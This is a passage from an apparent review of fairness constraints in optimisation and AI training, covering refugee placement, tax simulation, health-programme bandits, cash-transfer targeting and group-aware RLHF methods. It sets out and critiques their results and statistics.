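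Their second experiment, which is closer to training on outcomes, used a detailed simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm had to improve the rule for calculating insulin doses without making low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that made it more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The high-confidence version never did so in 200 trials, and it found better rules with one to five months of data. So a penalty in the reward gives weaker protection than a test the policy has to pass.

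The guarantee covers only harms that someone has defined, and it holds only if future cases resemble the data. Some versions also rely on approximations that are least reliable in small samples. More recent methods, such as the one in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), can still return no solution, because with too little data there may be no useful algorithm that can provide the required guarantee.

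### Small groups

How much data is enough depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. If $n$ people have a success rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a success rate of 15%, this gives:

| People in the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 percentage points |
| 500 | 3.1 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 percentage point |

Group B in the two towns has 50 members. If 15% of them find work in one year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%. That range includes B's 10% rate when the agency ignores the group and its 20% rate when the agency puts the group first. One year of results therefore can't show which policy the agency is using, let alone whether B is just above its floor.

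With this uncertainty, a high-confidence test can take years to pass. Suppose B's true rate is 15% and its floor is 10%. A test with 95% confidence needs about 315 people for an 80% chance of confirming that B is above the floor. At 50 arrivals a year, that takes more than six years. Passing is even less likely with more groups. If a policy is good for all of 20 groups, and each has an independent 80% chance of passing its test, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. The algorithm would nearly always return no solution, leaving everyone with the old policy, including the groups the constraints were supposed to help.

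The same limit applies to crossed attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 1,024 combinations, so a programme with 5,000 participants has an average of about five people in each. Eaton and colleagues' method can search all of these groups quickly, and the number of samples it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups. This is possible because the method measures each group's total reward, in which errors about small groups count for little. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an error of one percentage point in its contribution to the overall employment rate could be the difference between all of its members having work and none. Accurately enforcing a minimum average outcome for every small group would require far more data.

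### The AI Economist

Past records can also mislead because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) modelled this response in an early attempt to train a system on the welfare of a whole simulated society. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income. Each agent learned to maximise its own well-being, which rose with income after tax and fell with work. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents.

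The planner's reward at each step was the change in an index of social welfare. One version of the index averaged the agents' well-being, with more weight on those with low incomes, and another multiplied equality by productivity. Training was unstable at first, because every change in the tax rates changed what was best for the agents, and every change in their behaviour changed what was best for the planner. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by gradually introducing first the loss of well-being from working and then taxes, and by exposing the agents to random tax rates before the planner did most of its learning.

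They compared the learned taxes with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the economy with trade and construction, it did better:

| | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in income-weighted well-being over the Saez formula | 8% | 2% |
| Gain in equality × productivity over the Saez formula | 12% | 8.6% |

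The results for four agents came from an unusual tax schedule, with the highest rates on middle incomes. High earners learned to reduce their taxes by shifting income between years, but the planner's advantage remained. The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. It requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. The simulated tax records suggested a value of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3. Much of the difference arose because high earners who faced higher taxes bought less from low earners. An estimate from the records would have missed how taxes on high earners hurt the poorest agents.

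The planner had no floors, so either index could have risen while one agent became worse off. In an earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with an economy without taxes, so their product rose by about 31%. A low-skilled agent could have gained or lost from such a change, depending on how the planner achieved it. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner and also reported better social outcomes than the Saez formula in simulation. Zheng and colleagues warn that their simulated economies omit many choices and costs that real people face, and that nobody should apply the results to a real economy.

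## Tests on records from refugee, poverty and health programmes

Simulated economies contain only the people and choices their designers invented. Records from real programmes show how much people differ in what they need and how they respond to help. Freund and colleagues used such records to rerun a year of refugee placements under different rules.

### Refugee placement

Freund and colleagues used records from 2016, covering 1,175 cases at one of the largest US resettlement agencies and 1,543 in the Netherlands. A case is a person or family to be resettled in one of 27 places in the US or 35 in the Netherlands. For each place, a model trained on earlier arrivals used characteristics such as age, education and language to predict a newcomer's chance of finding work within 90 days in the US or two years in the Netherlands. They grouped the US cases by country of origin, into 26 groups of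 1 to 331 cases. They grouped the Dutch cases by age, into ten brackets, and separately by education, into seven.

Cases arrive one at a time, and the agency has to place each one before it knows who will come next. If it sent everyone to the place where their own chances were best, the places with good prospects for everybody would soon be full. Bid-price control, a method first developed for accepting or refusing bookings, deals with this by putting a price on each place. It sends case $t$ to the place $j$ with the highest value of

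$$w_{tj} - \mu_j$$

where $w_{tj}$ is the predicted chance of work and $\mu_j$ estimates how much later arrivals lose when someone takes a slot there.

This method maximises total employment without regard to groups, yet it nearly satisfied a no-harm constraint with a lottery as the baseline. Only some small US groups did worse than they would have in a lottery. But the method did little for the groups with the poorest prospects. The two oldest Dutch age brackets, one education group and several nationalities fell well short of the max-min floor, which is the same for every group. In several comparisons, the worst-served group had less than half the employment that the floor required.

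Freund and colleagues' first remedy, Amplified Bid Price Control, adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_g$ for each group's floor and chooses the place with the highest value of

$$(1 + \lambda_g)\,w_{tj} - \mu_j$$

Suppose a refugee has a 50% chance of work in a city, where the algorithm subtracts 0.2 from the score for using a slot, and a 35% chance in a town, where there is no deduction. Without a multiplier, the city scores 0.30 and the town 0.35, so the refugee goes to the town. A multiplier of 0.5 adds half the chance of work to each score, so the city scores 0.55 and the town 0.525, and the refugee goes to the city. The algorithm sets all the deductions and multipliers before the year begins, using simulated arrivals.

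A second algorithm, Conservative Bid Price Control, adds safeguards for small groups. The next table shows total employment as a percentage of the most an agency could achieve if it knew in advance who would arrive and had no floors to meet. The floors come from the lottery, the max-min rule, or what each group could achieve with its proportional share of every place.

| Groups | Source of the floors | Best possible with the floors | Bid prices, no floors | Amplified | Conservative |
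|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, by age | Max-min | 97% | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| | Proportional share | 100% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| | Lottery | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Dutch, by education | Max-min | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| | Proportional share | 100% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| | Lottery | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| US, by country of origin | Max-min | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| | Proportional share | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
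| | Lottery | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The max-min rule for age groups loses the most jobs. Of every 1,000 jobs in the best assignment, it loses about 30 even with perfect foresight. Without foresight or floors, an agency already loses about 20. The amplified algorithm loses another 20, and the conservative one another 30. In the other eight comparisons, the floors produce at most 20 fewer jobs than ordinary bid prices. An actual lottery would produce only 460 jobs per 1,000 in the Netherlands and 670 in the US. With ten groups, the proven worst case for the max-min rule is a loss of about two thirds, although that theorem uses a somewhat different measure of each group's outcome.

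The floors reduce the total benefit only slightly, partly because plain optimisation already meets some of them and partly because people in different groups often have similar prospects. Suppose a member of group A has a 70% chance of work in one place and 40% in another, while a member of group B has 68% and 39%. Giving A the better place produces 1.09 expected jobs, and giving it to B instead produces 1.08. The swap raises B's chance of work by 29 percentage points and lowers A's by 30, so a floor that barely changes the total can still greatly reduce some people's chances.

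### Why the first algorithm fails small groups

The amplified algorithm aims for a floor that the average arrival from a group can expect to reach. A small group can easily miss it by chance. If predicted chances have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for 300 people has a standard deviation of less than 1 point, but the average for three people has one of almost 9. Bad timing also affects small groups more. When the place the algorithm selects is full, it uses the place with the most room left, and one such placement late in the year can greatly lower the average of a group of three. In the US data, 12 of the 26 groups had only a few cases.

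Freund and colleagues prove that a group's possible shortfall shrinks as the group grows. But with the constants in their theorem, the bound is more than 100 percentage points even for the largest US group, so the evidence that the algorithm works for large groups comes from the reruns. In the Dutch data, the worst-served group reached at least 91% of its floor on average, whichever rule set the floors. A group with a floor of 20% might end up at about 18%.

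The conservative algorithm keeps a running total of how far each group is above or below its floor. If a group looks likely to miss its floor even when its later members get good placements, the algorithm sends the current person wherever they have the best chance of work. It reserves a few slots in every location for this purpose and limits how many one group can use. In the US data, the worst-served group reached at least 92% of its floor on average. Large groups fell slightly below their floors more often than under the amplified algorithm, so they bore some of the losses from protecting small groups.

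### Predictions treated as facts

Freund and colleagues assume that the predicted chances of work are completely accurate, and they use the same predictions to choose and score placements. This makes any optimised assignment look better than it is. Suppose a refugee really has a 40% chance of work in each of the 35 Dutch places, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest prediction will then be about 50%, and the rerun will show a ten-point gain that doesn't exist.

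A lottery doesn't favour placements with overestimated outcomes, so these reruns probably exaggerate its disadvantage. Estimates of how much the floors reduce overall outcomes are more trustworthy, because they compare assignments that all rely on the same predictions. But the predictions are likely to be worst for small groups, since the training data may include only a few people from a rare country of origin. Such a group's actual outcomes could fall below its floor even when its predicted outcomes meet it.

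Past placements can also bias the models. If case officers sent the most determined people to one city, and the records contain no measure of determination, the model will overestimate how much the city contributed to their success.

### Choosing the fairest policy on the frontier

Freund and colleagues fix the floors first and then maximise the total. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, instead choose the policy on the Pareto frontier that does best on a fairness measure. The fairness measure determines the group weights, so the designer doesn't have to choose them.

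They applied this to an entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates in North America. It had 335 final applicants, of whom about 27% were women, and the policy could select at most 150. The outcome was whether the applicant was working in the start-up after the programme ended. These are some of the results when the policy could consider characteristics such as an applicant's subject and experience:

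| Policy | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, may consider gender | 37.6% | 27.2% | 30.0% |
| Highest total, may not consider gender | 28.8% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| As above, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% | 28.3% |
| On the frontier, with the most similar selection rates | 43.3% | 20.8% | 26.8% |

The third policy's constraint helped women compared with the gender-blind policy, but they did better still under the first policy, which could consider gender. Men also did slightly better under the first policy than under the third. The theorems about hiding group membership predict this pattern.

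The last policy has a price of fairness of 11%. Compared with the first, it results in 15 more women and 47 fewer men in start-ups per thousand applicants. The weight that Viviano and Bradic's method arrived at here counts a gain to one woman about 34 times as much as the same gain to one man. This would be at least as hard to justify to the public as weights fixed in advance, which Viviano and Bradic argue would be hard to justify.

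The sample included only about 89 women, and the method estimated the policies' results from the same records it used to choose them. A difference of four or five points could easily disappear with new applicants. The programme also didn't select its participants at random, so the estimates depend on the method having adjusted for everything that influenced selection.

### Monitors and phone calls

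Health programmes often have to choose which patients to help each week. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies a standard model of this problem. Each patient moves between states, such as taking part and having dropped out, with probabilities that depend on whether the programme intervenes. The usual method calculates a Whittle index for each patient, which is the penalty on intervening that would make intervening and waiting equally worthwhile. The programme then helps the patients with the highest indices.

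The index favours whoever responds most. Killian and colleagues imagine a diabetes programme with a few blood sugar monitors to send out. One group of patients is good with technology and improves quickly with a monitor, a second responds more slowly, and a third improves with or without one. Allocating by the index would send the monitors to the first group. Giving every group equal access would waste some of them on the third. Killian and colleagues instead divide the budget between the groups according to outcomes and use the index only within each group. Under the max-min rule, each extra unit of budget goes to whichever group currently has the lowest expected average outcome.

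Killian and colleagues also tried the Nash product, which turned out to favour small groups. One more intervention might raise the total benefit of a group of five from 2 to 2.5, an increase of 25%, and that of a group of fifty from 20 to 20.5, an increase of 2.5%. The Nash product grows more with the larger proportional increase, so the small group gets the help first. They corrected this by copying members of the smaller groups until all the groups were equally large, solving the optimisation problem, and then scaling the budgets back.

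For their main test, Killian and colleagues simulated 300 diabetes patients in six groups defined by age and sex, with 75 interventions available in each of 20 rounds. They took the chances of improving or dropping out from published totals and a large health database, not from following individual patients. They report outcomes 3 to 5 times more balanced than under the usual method, but this range covers three different test settings. For diabetes, their headline result is a policy that is three times more balanced and keeps 90% of the greatest possible gain. When only blood sugar counted, the max-min rule made outcomes 1.5 times more balanced with almost no loss of overall benefit.

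"Balanced" here refers to the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes, which is 0 when they are all equal. A fall from 0.3 to 0.1 and a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 would both count as three times more balanced, although the second gap was small to begin with. How much a fairness rule lowers the total outcome also depends on whether the worst-off groups respond to help. In an invented population where two of five groups hardly responded, the max-min rule spent heavily on them as the budget grew, which lowered the total outcome. The corrected Nash product avoided most of this loss.

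A planner of the same type schedules phone calls for Armman, an Indian non-profit that sends pregnant women and new mothers weekly recorded health messages. Many stop listening, and a small staff calls some of them to encourage them to continue. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) used ten weeks of records from 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, where staff could make 71 calls a week to the group. The planner's reward was 1 for each mother who listened to more than 30 seconds of that week's message and 0 for each who did not.

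Armman's staff objected that the planner gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. They measure risk by counting three disadvantages: little education, low income and not owning a phone. Low-risk mothers usually have other sources of help, so persuading one of them to listen matters less, but the reward counted every listener equally.

Jain and colleagues tried to shift calls towards high-risk mothers by changing the reward by hand. They gave low-risk mothers a reward of 0.3 whether they listened or not, so that calling them gained nothing, and left the reward for high-risk mothers unchanged. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers then had no chance of ever receiving a call. The planner was still maximising listening, so it concentrated calls on the high-risk mothers for whom they increased listening most. The average for high-risk mothers would not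 have shown that so many were excluded.

Jain and colleagues' own method starts from an instruction, such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers". It edits the past records to follow the instruction, then searches for individual rewards that would lead the planner to make those choices. Only 7 high-risk mothers were then left with no chance of a call. The effect on listening was much smaller:

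| Instruction | Change in calls to the target group | Change in its listening |
|---|---|---|
| Move up to 30 calls a week to high-risk mothers | +18% | +0.3% |
| Favour less educated mothers | +25% | +0.4% |
| Favour mothers who don't own a phone | +54% | +1% |
| Favour mothers whose listening depends most on a call | +260% | +11% |

The new rewards changed who received calls far more than who listened. Listening is a proxy for health, so a small rise among high-risk mothers could still be worth more than a larger one among other mothers. Armman believes that high-risk mothers have more to gain, but the simulation can't test this. The instruction with by far the largest effect on listening was based on treatment effects and took no account of disadvantage.

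### The worst-off or those who gain most

Most anti-poverty programmes choose the poorest households. If everyone gained equally from help, any welfare function that favours the worse-off would agree. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, tested whether the poorest households also gained the most, using data on 4,749 households from a trial of cash payments in rural Kenya. Their planner chooses whom to pay so as to maximise

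$$\sum_h W\big(Y_h^0 + T_h \Delta_h\big)$$

where $Y_h^0$ is household $h$'s consumption without the payment, $\Delta_h$ is the treatment effect, and $T_h$ is 1 for households that get the payment and 0 for the rest. The function $W$ counts gains to the poor for more, so the planner has to weigh need against the size of the gain.

Haushofer and colleagues predicted how deprived each household would be without the payment and how much it would gain from it, then compared the most deprived half with the half that gained most. The two halves overlap. Without the payment, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most, but the payment's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most. A planner with a logarithmic welfare function would count a gain to the poorer half about 1.8 times as much, so on these averages alone the two considerations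 nearly cancel. When the planner chose household by household, even with that strong a preference for redistribution, it selected at least as many of the households that gained most as of the most deprived. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, concludes that choosing by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

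Households headed by middle-aged people were more likely to be among those that gained most, while households headed by the young or the old were more likely to be deprived. A system trained to maximise the total effect would therefore tend to pass over them. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to those who can make the most of it while other programmes remove the barriers that hold back the most deprived, such as female-headed households and minorities with poor access to markets, but this is reasonable only if those programmes exist.

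In Morocco, *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation* (2024) also found that more deprived households benefited less from cash payments, as measured by children's maths scores. One possible reason is that the poorest families found it harder to meet the conditions attached to most of the payments, and so received less money. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compared cash with a child nutrition programme. Machine learning could identify which households would do better with each on a given outcome. But households that gained more from cash on one outcome didn't reliably gain more on another, so even individual targeting improved a broad measure of welfare only modestly. Predicting who benefits may therefore help a planner less when an index combines more outcomes.

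Predicting treatment effects also requires far more data than predicting who is badly off. Any programme with past records can estimate how people fare without help, but estimating treatment effects requires a comparison group as well. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) used data from five randomised trials to compare a policy of helping the people with the worst predicted outcomes with one of helping those with the largest predicted effects.

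They then worked out how strongly a planner would have to favour the worse-off before the first policy became the better choice. The last column of the next table compares a person worse off than three quarters of the participants with one worse off than only a quarter of them, after the researchers had introduced a small bias into the effect estimates:

| Trial | Outcome | How much more the worse-off person must count |
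|---|---|---|
| Grants to very poor households in India | Spending | No more |
| Job training in the US | Income | More than the limit of 100 times |
| Liquorice solution after surgery | Throat pain | No more |
| Acupuncture | Headaches | About 6 times |
| Smaller school classes in Tennessee | Test scores | About 12 times |

Only the result for class sizes was statistically significant. In two of the five trials, choosing the worst-off did at least as well, even for a planner who cared only about the total. So with the data most programmes have, targeting by treatment effect offers no reliable advantage.

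Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better predictor by letting the policy that targets by effect use participants' observed outcomes. That policy did better than choosing the worst-off in all five trials, and at the same small level of bias, no weight up to the limit reversed this. They also removed up to 40% of the data in a way that distorted the estimates, to imitate records from programmes without random assignment. Targeting by effect usually still did better, even for planners who moderately favoured the worse-off, but choosing the worst-off did better in the Indian trial under the Nash product when the distortion was heavy. They conclude that weak prediction is a bigger obstacle than biased data or a concern for equality.

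However, the simulated predictor had an unfair advantage because each participant's observed outcome helped determine both their rank and their measured benefit. A pupil who happened to do well on the day of the test therefore looked like one whom a small class had helped. The results show how much near-perfect prediction might help, but predictions may never get close to that accuracy, even with better data. A programme without a large randomised trial has little reason to stop choosing the worst-off.

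### Reactions that the records don't contain

None of these studies used the new rule to decide where a family lived or who received a payment, so the records can't show how people would have reacted to it. Freund and colleagues treat each refugee's chance of work as independent of who else arrives. If an algorithm sent forty people with similar skills to a town that had previously received four, they might compete for the same jobs. The loss would fall mainly on the group the algorithm had tried to help, because it would have sent them there to meet that group's floor. Freund and colleagues also designed their algorithms for a system in which case workers make the final decision, and case workers could overrule the recommendations more often for some groups than for others.

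An earlier analysis of the Kenyan programme estimated that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50, so some of the benefit went to people who had not been selected for payments. Haushofer and colleagues found no sizable differences in how much households gained from this wider activity, but they could study only the pattern of payments in the trial. If every payment went to households with good investment opportunities, their poorer neighbours might gain through wages and trade or lose as prices rose, and finding out which would require a trial of that rule.

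## Experiments with language models

Developers of language models usually don't know which group a user belongs to or what later happens to that user, so most research on protecting subgroups in language-model training uses raters' comparisons of responses. The subgroups in this research are sets of raters who want different things.

### How averaging favours the majority

Standard training fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. The reward model gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and predicts that a rater will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

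$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Suppose 80% of comparisons come from a majority who prefer a detailed answer to a concise one 70% of the time. The other 20% come from a minority who prefer the detailed answer only 10% of the time. Overall, the detailed answer wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% of comparisons. A single reward model fits that figure by scoring the detailed answer 0.32 higher than the concise one. A reward model fitted to the minority's comparisons alone would score it 2.2 lower.

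The average is 12 points from the majority's rate and 48 points from the minority's. Each group's distance from the average is the other group's share multiplied by the 60-point difference between their rates, so the average always fits the smaller group worse. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound of the same form for the error in the reward model's parameters, and a similar one for the language model trained with that reward model.

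Training on the reward can then turn a narrow majority into a near-monopoly. Developers usually maximise

$$E[r(y)] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{ref}$. If the original model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the detailed answer 96% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty is itself a source of bias, and call the extreme case "preference collapse".

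Chakraborty and colleagues measured the first step with two groups of raters played by GPT-4. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and checked how often a single reward model agreed with each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

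Even at two to one, the reward model is no more useful for predicting the minority's preferences than a coin toss, which would agree with each group half the time. The problem is also easy to miss, because overall agreement on test data with the same ten-to-one mix as the training data would be 69%, about the same as with equal groups.

A single reward model can fit groups with conflicting preferences poorly even when no group is a majority. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. One group preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred 60 to 90, and the third preferred technical, formal answers of 40 to 60. A single reward model matched the three groups' choices 41%, 56% and 40% of the time. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters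 by the answers they preferred and trained a reward model for each. Agreement rose to 69%, 64% and 73%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6.

Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to a majority dominating two minorities, but the three groups were the same size, with 20 raters each. Their experiment instead shows that one simple model can't represent three incompatible tastes. They held back a quarter of the raters for testing, which left only about 80 test comparisons per group, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The improvement in all three groups is more convincing than the change in the gap. They trained only the reward models, each a simple logistic regression, and no language model.

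### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed applying the max-min rule to language models. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi \ \min_u \ E_\pi[r_u(y)] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where $r_u$ is a reward model for group $u$. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best explains their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. It then trains the language model in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward.

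In a small test, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to continue film reviews. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while max-min training made them positive and short. This was a fairly easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. These are the results for the second group in each pair, which was the minority when the groups were unequal:

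| Pair | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | 56% |
| 3 | 53% | 45% | 56% |

The first group's figures stayed between 53% and 58% throughout. In the middle column, the minority preferred the original model more than half the time, so training on the average violated a no-harm constraint with the original model as the baseline. The max-min models appear to have been trained on equal groups, so the first column is the fairer comparison, and the gains there are 8, 2 and 3 points. The minority's losses and gains have the same direction in all three pairs, but their size is very uncertain because, with 50 test prompts, the margin of error is about 14 points.

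The max-min rule also needs a common scale to identify the worst-off group, and preference data doesn't supply one. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score in a group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group has the lowest reward. In the example of detailed and concise answers, suppose the designer gives each group's less preferred answer a score of zero. Ignoring the penalty, the rule then gives the detailed answer 72% of the time. If the designer adds 1 to both of the minority's scores, the rule gives the detailed answer every time. An employment rate avoids this problem because it measures every group on the same scale.

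### When the minority is a small share of the data

A separate reward model for each group learns only from that group's comparisons. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the model for a group that supplies 1% of the data has about ten times the error of a model trained on the whole dataset. If the smallest group is also the worst served, the max-min rule trains the language model on the least reliable scores.

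*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reduces this error by sharing part of the reward model across groups. The model describes each response by a few traits, which it learns from everyone's comparisons. For each group, it learns only how much weight to give each trait. A small group's data then has to determine a few weights instead of a whole reward model.

They tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, and on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In the maths test, the majority wanted short, correct answers and the minority wanted correct answers with the reasoning laid out through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after max-min training with separate or shared reward models:

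| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training on the groups' true scores, which a real developer wouldn't have, reached 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for maths. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, sharing traits closed about two fifths of the gap to those scores in both tests. In maths, separate models did better than sharing traits once the minority supplied 15%. This makes sense, because forcing a group's tastes into a mixture of common traits helps when data is scarce but hurts when it isn't. The maths scores are erratic, though. Separate models did worse with a 5% share than with 1%, which a shortage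 of data can't explain.

The groups in both tests were designed to have a trait in common: brevity in the reviews and correctness in the maths. Groups with less in common would gain less from sharing. Mukherjee and colleagues also state a theorem in which every group's error depends on the size of the whole dataset. Taken literally, it would apply even to a group that supplied no comparisons, even though nobody could work out that group's weights. The theorem is therefore probably too optimistic about very small groups, although the experiments still favour sharing.

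### Average, minimum and adaptive weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compare three ways of combining the groups' rewards. The first takes the average and the second takes the minimum. The third, adaptive weighting, keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group, made up of 80% of the old score and 20% of the latest result, and sets the group's weight in proportion to

$$e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$$

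A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, but no group's weight falls to zero. When all groups score nearly the same, the method is close to a plain average.

The data came from two sets of opinion surveys, one covering different countries and the other covering groups within the United States, such as Protestants or people without a high-school diploma. A language model had to produce one answer for everybody, either the share of people choosing each option or a ranking of the options. Its reward from each group was the similarity between that answer and the group's opinions. Not every group had answered every question, so the targets were predictions from another model. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are for the worst-served group:

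| Task | Language model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Shares, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Rankings, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
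| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Rankings, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Adaptive weighting usually did best for the worst-served group and usually had the highest average across groups. The minimum did slightly better for the worst-served group in the US rankings with Llama and Qwen. It also reached a higher average, 0.82 against 0.78, when the small Qwen model predicted shares for US groups.

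The rule designed to maximise the lowest score usually produced a lower minimum than adaptive weighting did. This couldn't happen with perfect training, so the fault must lie in the training. Srewa and colleagues explain that the rule uses only the lowest-scoring group's reward at each step. This wastes information, because much of what the model needs to learn, such as which options almost nobody chooses, is the same for every group. Progress can also stall once the worst-served group improves and another takes its place. The game between a learner and a regulator has the same abrupt switches, but its final result is a mixture of all the policies. A developer who keeps only the last model doesn't get the benefit of that averaging.

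The method also appears to take the minimum separately for each question, so training raises the average of these minimums. The lowest score might be Nigeria's on one question and Germany's on the next. The table instead reports the lowest of the groups' average scores.

Before this training, Gemma's worst-served country had a ranking score of 0.43. Only adaptive weighting improved on that score. Training on the average lowered it to 0.36, and training on the minimum lowered it to 0.42, so a method can beat training on the average and still leave the worst-served group slightly worse off than before.

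### Parity constraints on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply the constraint one step earlier, to the reward model. Their method, FARO, trains a single reward model and uses Lagrange multipliers to limit how much its performance differs between groups. The simplest version compares

$$q_i = E\big[P(y_{preferred} \succ y_{rejected}) \mid \text{group } i\big]$$

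which is the average probability the reward model gives to the choice that group $i$'s raters actually made. Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity. In effect, it requires the model to predict every group's choices about equally well. Other versions also take account of whether the model's prediction was right, or compare groups only among people who share an attribute such as age. To save computation, the method compares every group with a single reference group. With ten groups, that means 9 comparisons instead of 45, but two groups that may each differ from the reference by 2 points can differ from each other by 4.

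With high probability, the reward model is guaranteed to keep the difference between groups on new data within the permitted amount plus a margin with three parts. The first part is the error left over in each round of training, and the second shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. More computing reduces both. The third part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group, so halving this part takes four times as much data from that group.

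The guarantee for the language model is weaker. Choi and colleagues state that a model trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small allowance, but this doesn't ensure that it will meet the limit set for the reward model. The argument also relies on the claim that a fairer reward can't lead to a less fair language model. This claim is open to doubt, because a reward model can be equally accurate for two groups on recorded comparisons and still be wrong for one of them on new answers that the language model produces during training. A second result limits how much fairness can deteriorate during training to $\sqrt{2D_{KL}}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the trained model's distance from the original. Once that distance reaches 0.5, the limit is 100 percentage points, so the result no longer rules out any amount of deterioration.

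The experiments do not test this step. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of comparisons that records raters' backgrounds, and used them to choose between answers. One test, BBQ, uses questions such as which of two people is bad at maths when the text gives no way of knowing. With the demographic parity version, Gemma-2-2B's bias score on such questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and its accuracy barely changed. Two other models improved by about 2 to 3 points. In a second test, a reward model picked one of ten responses to prompts that mention attributes such as disability. All three versions lowered toxicity, by a lot for Gemma and by little for the others.

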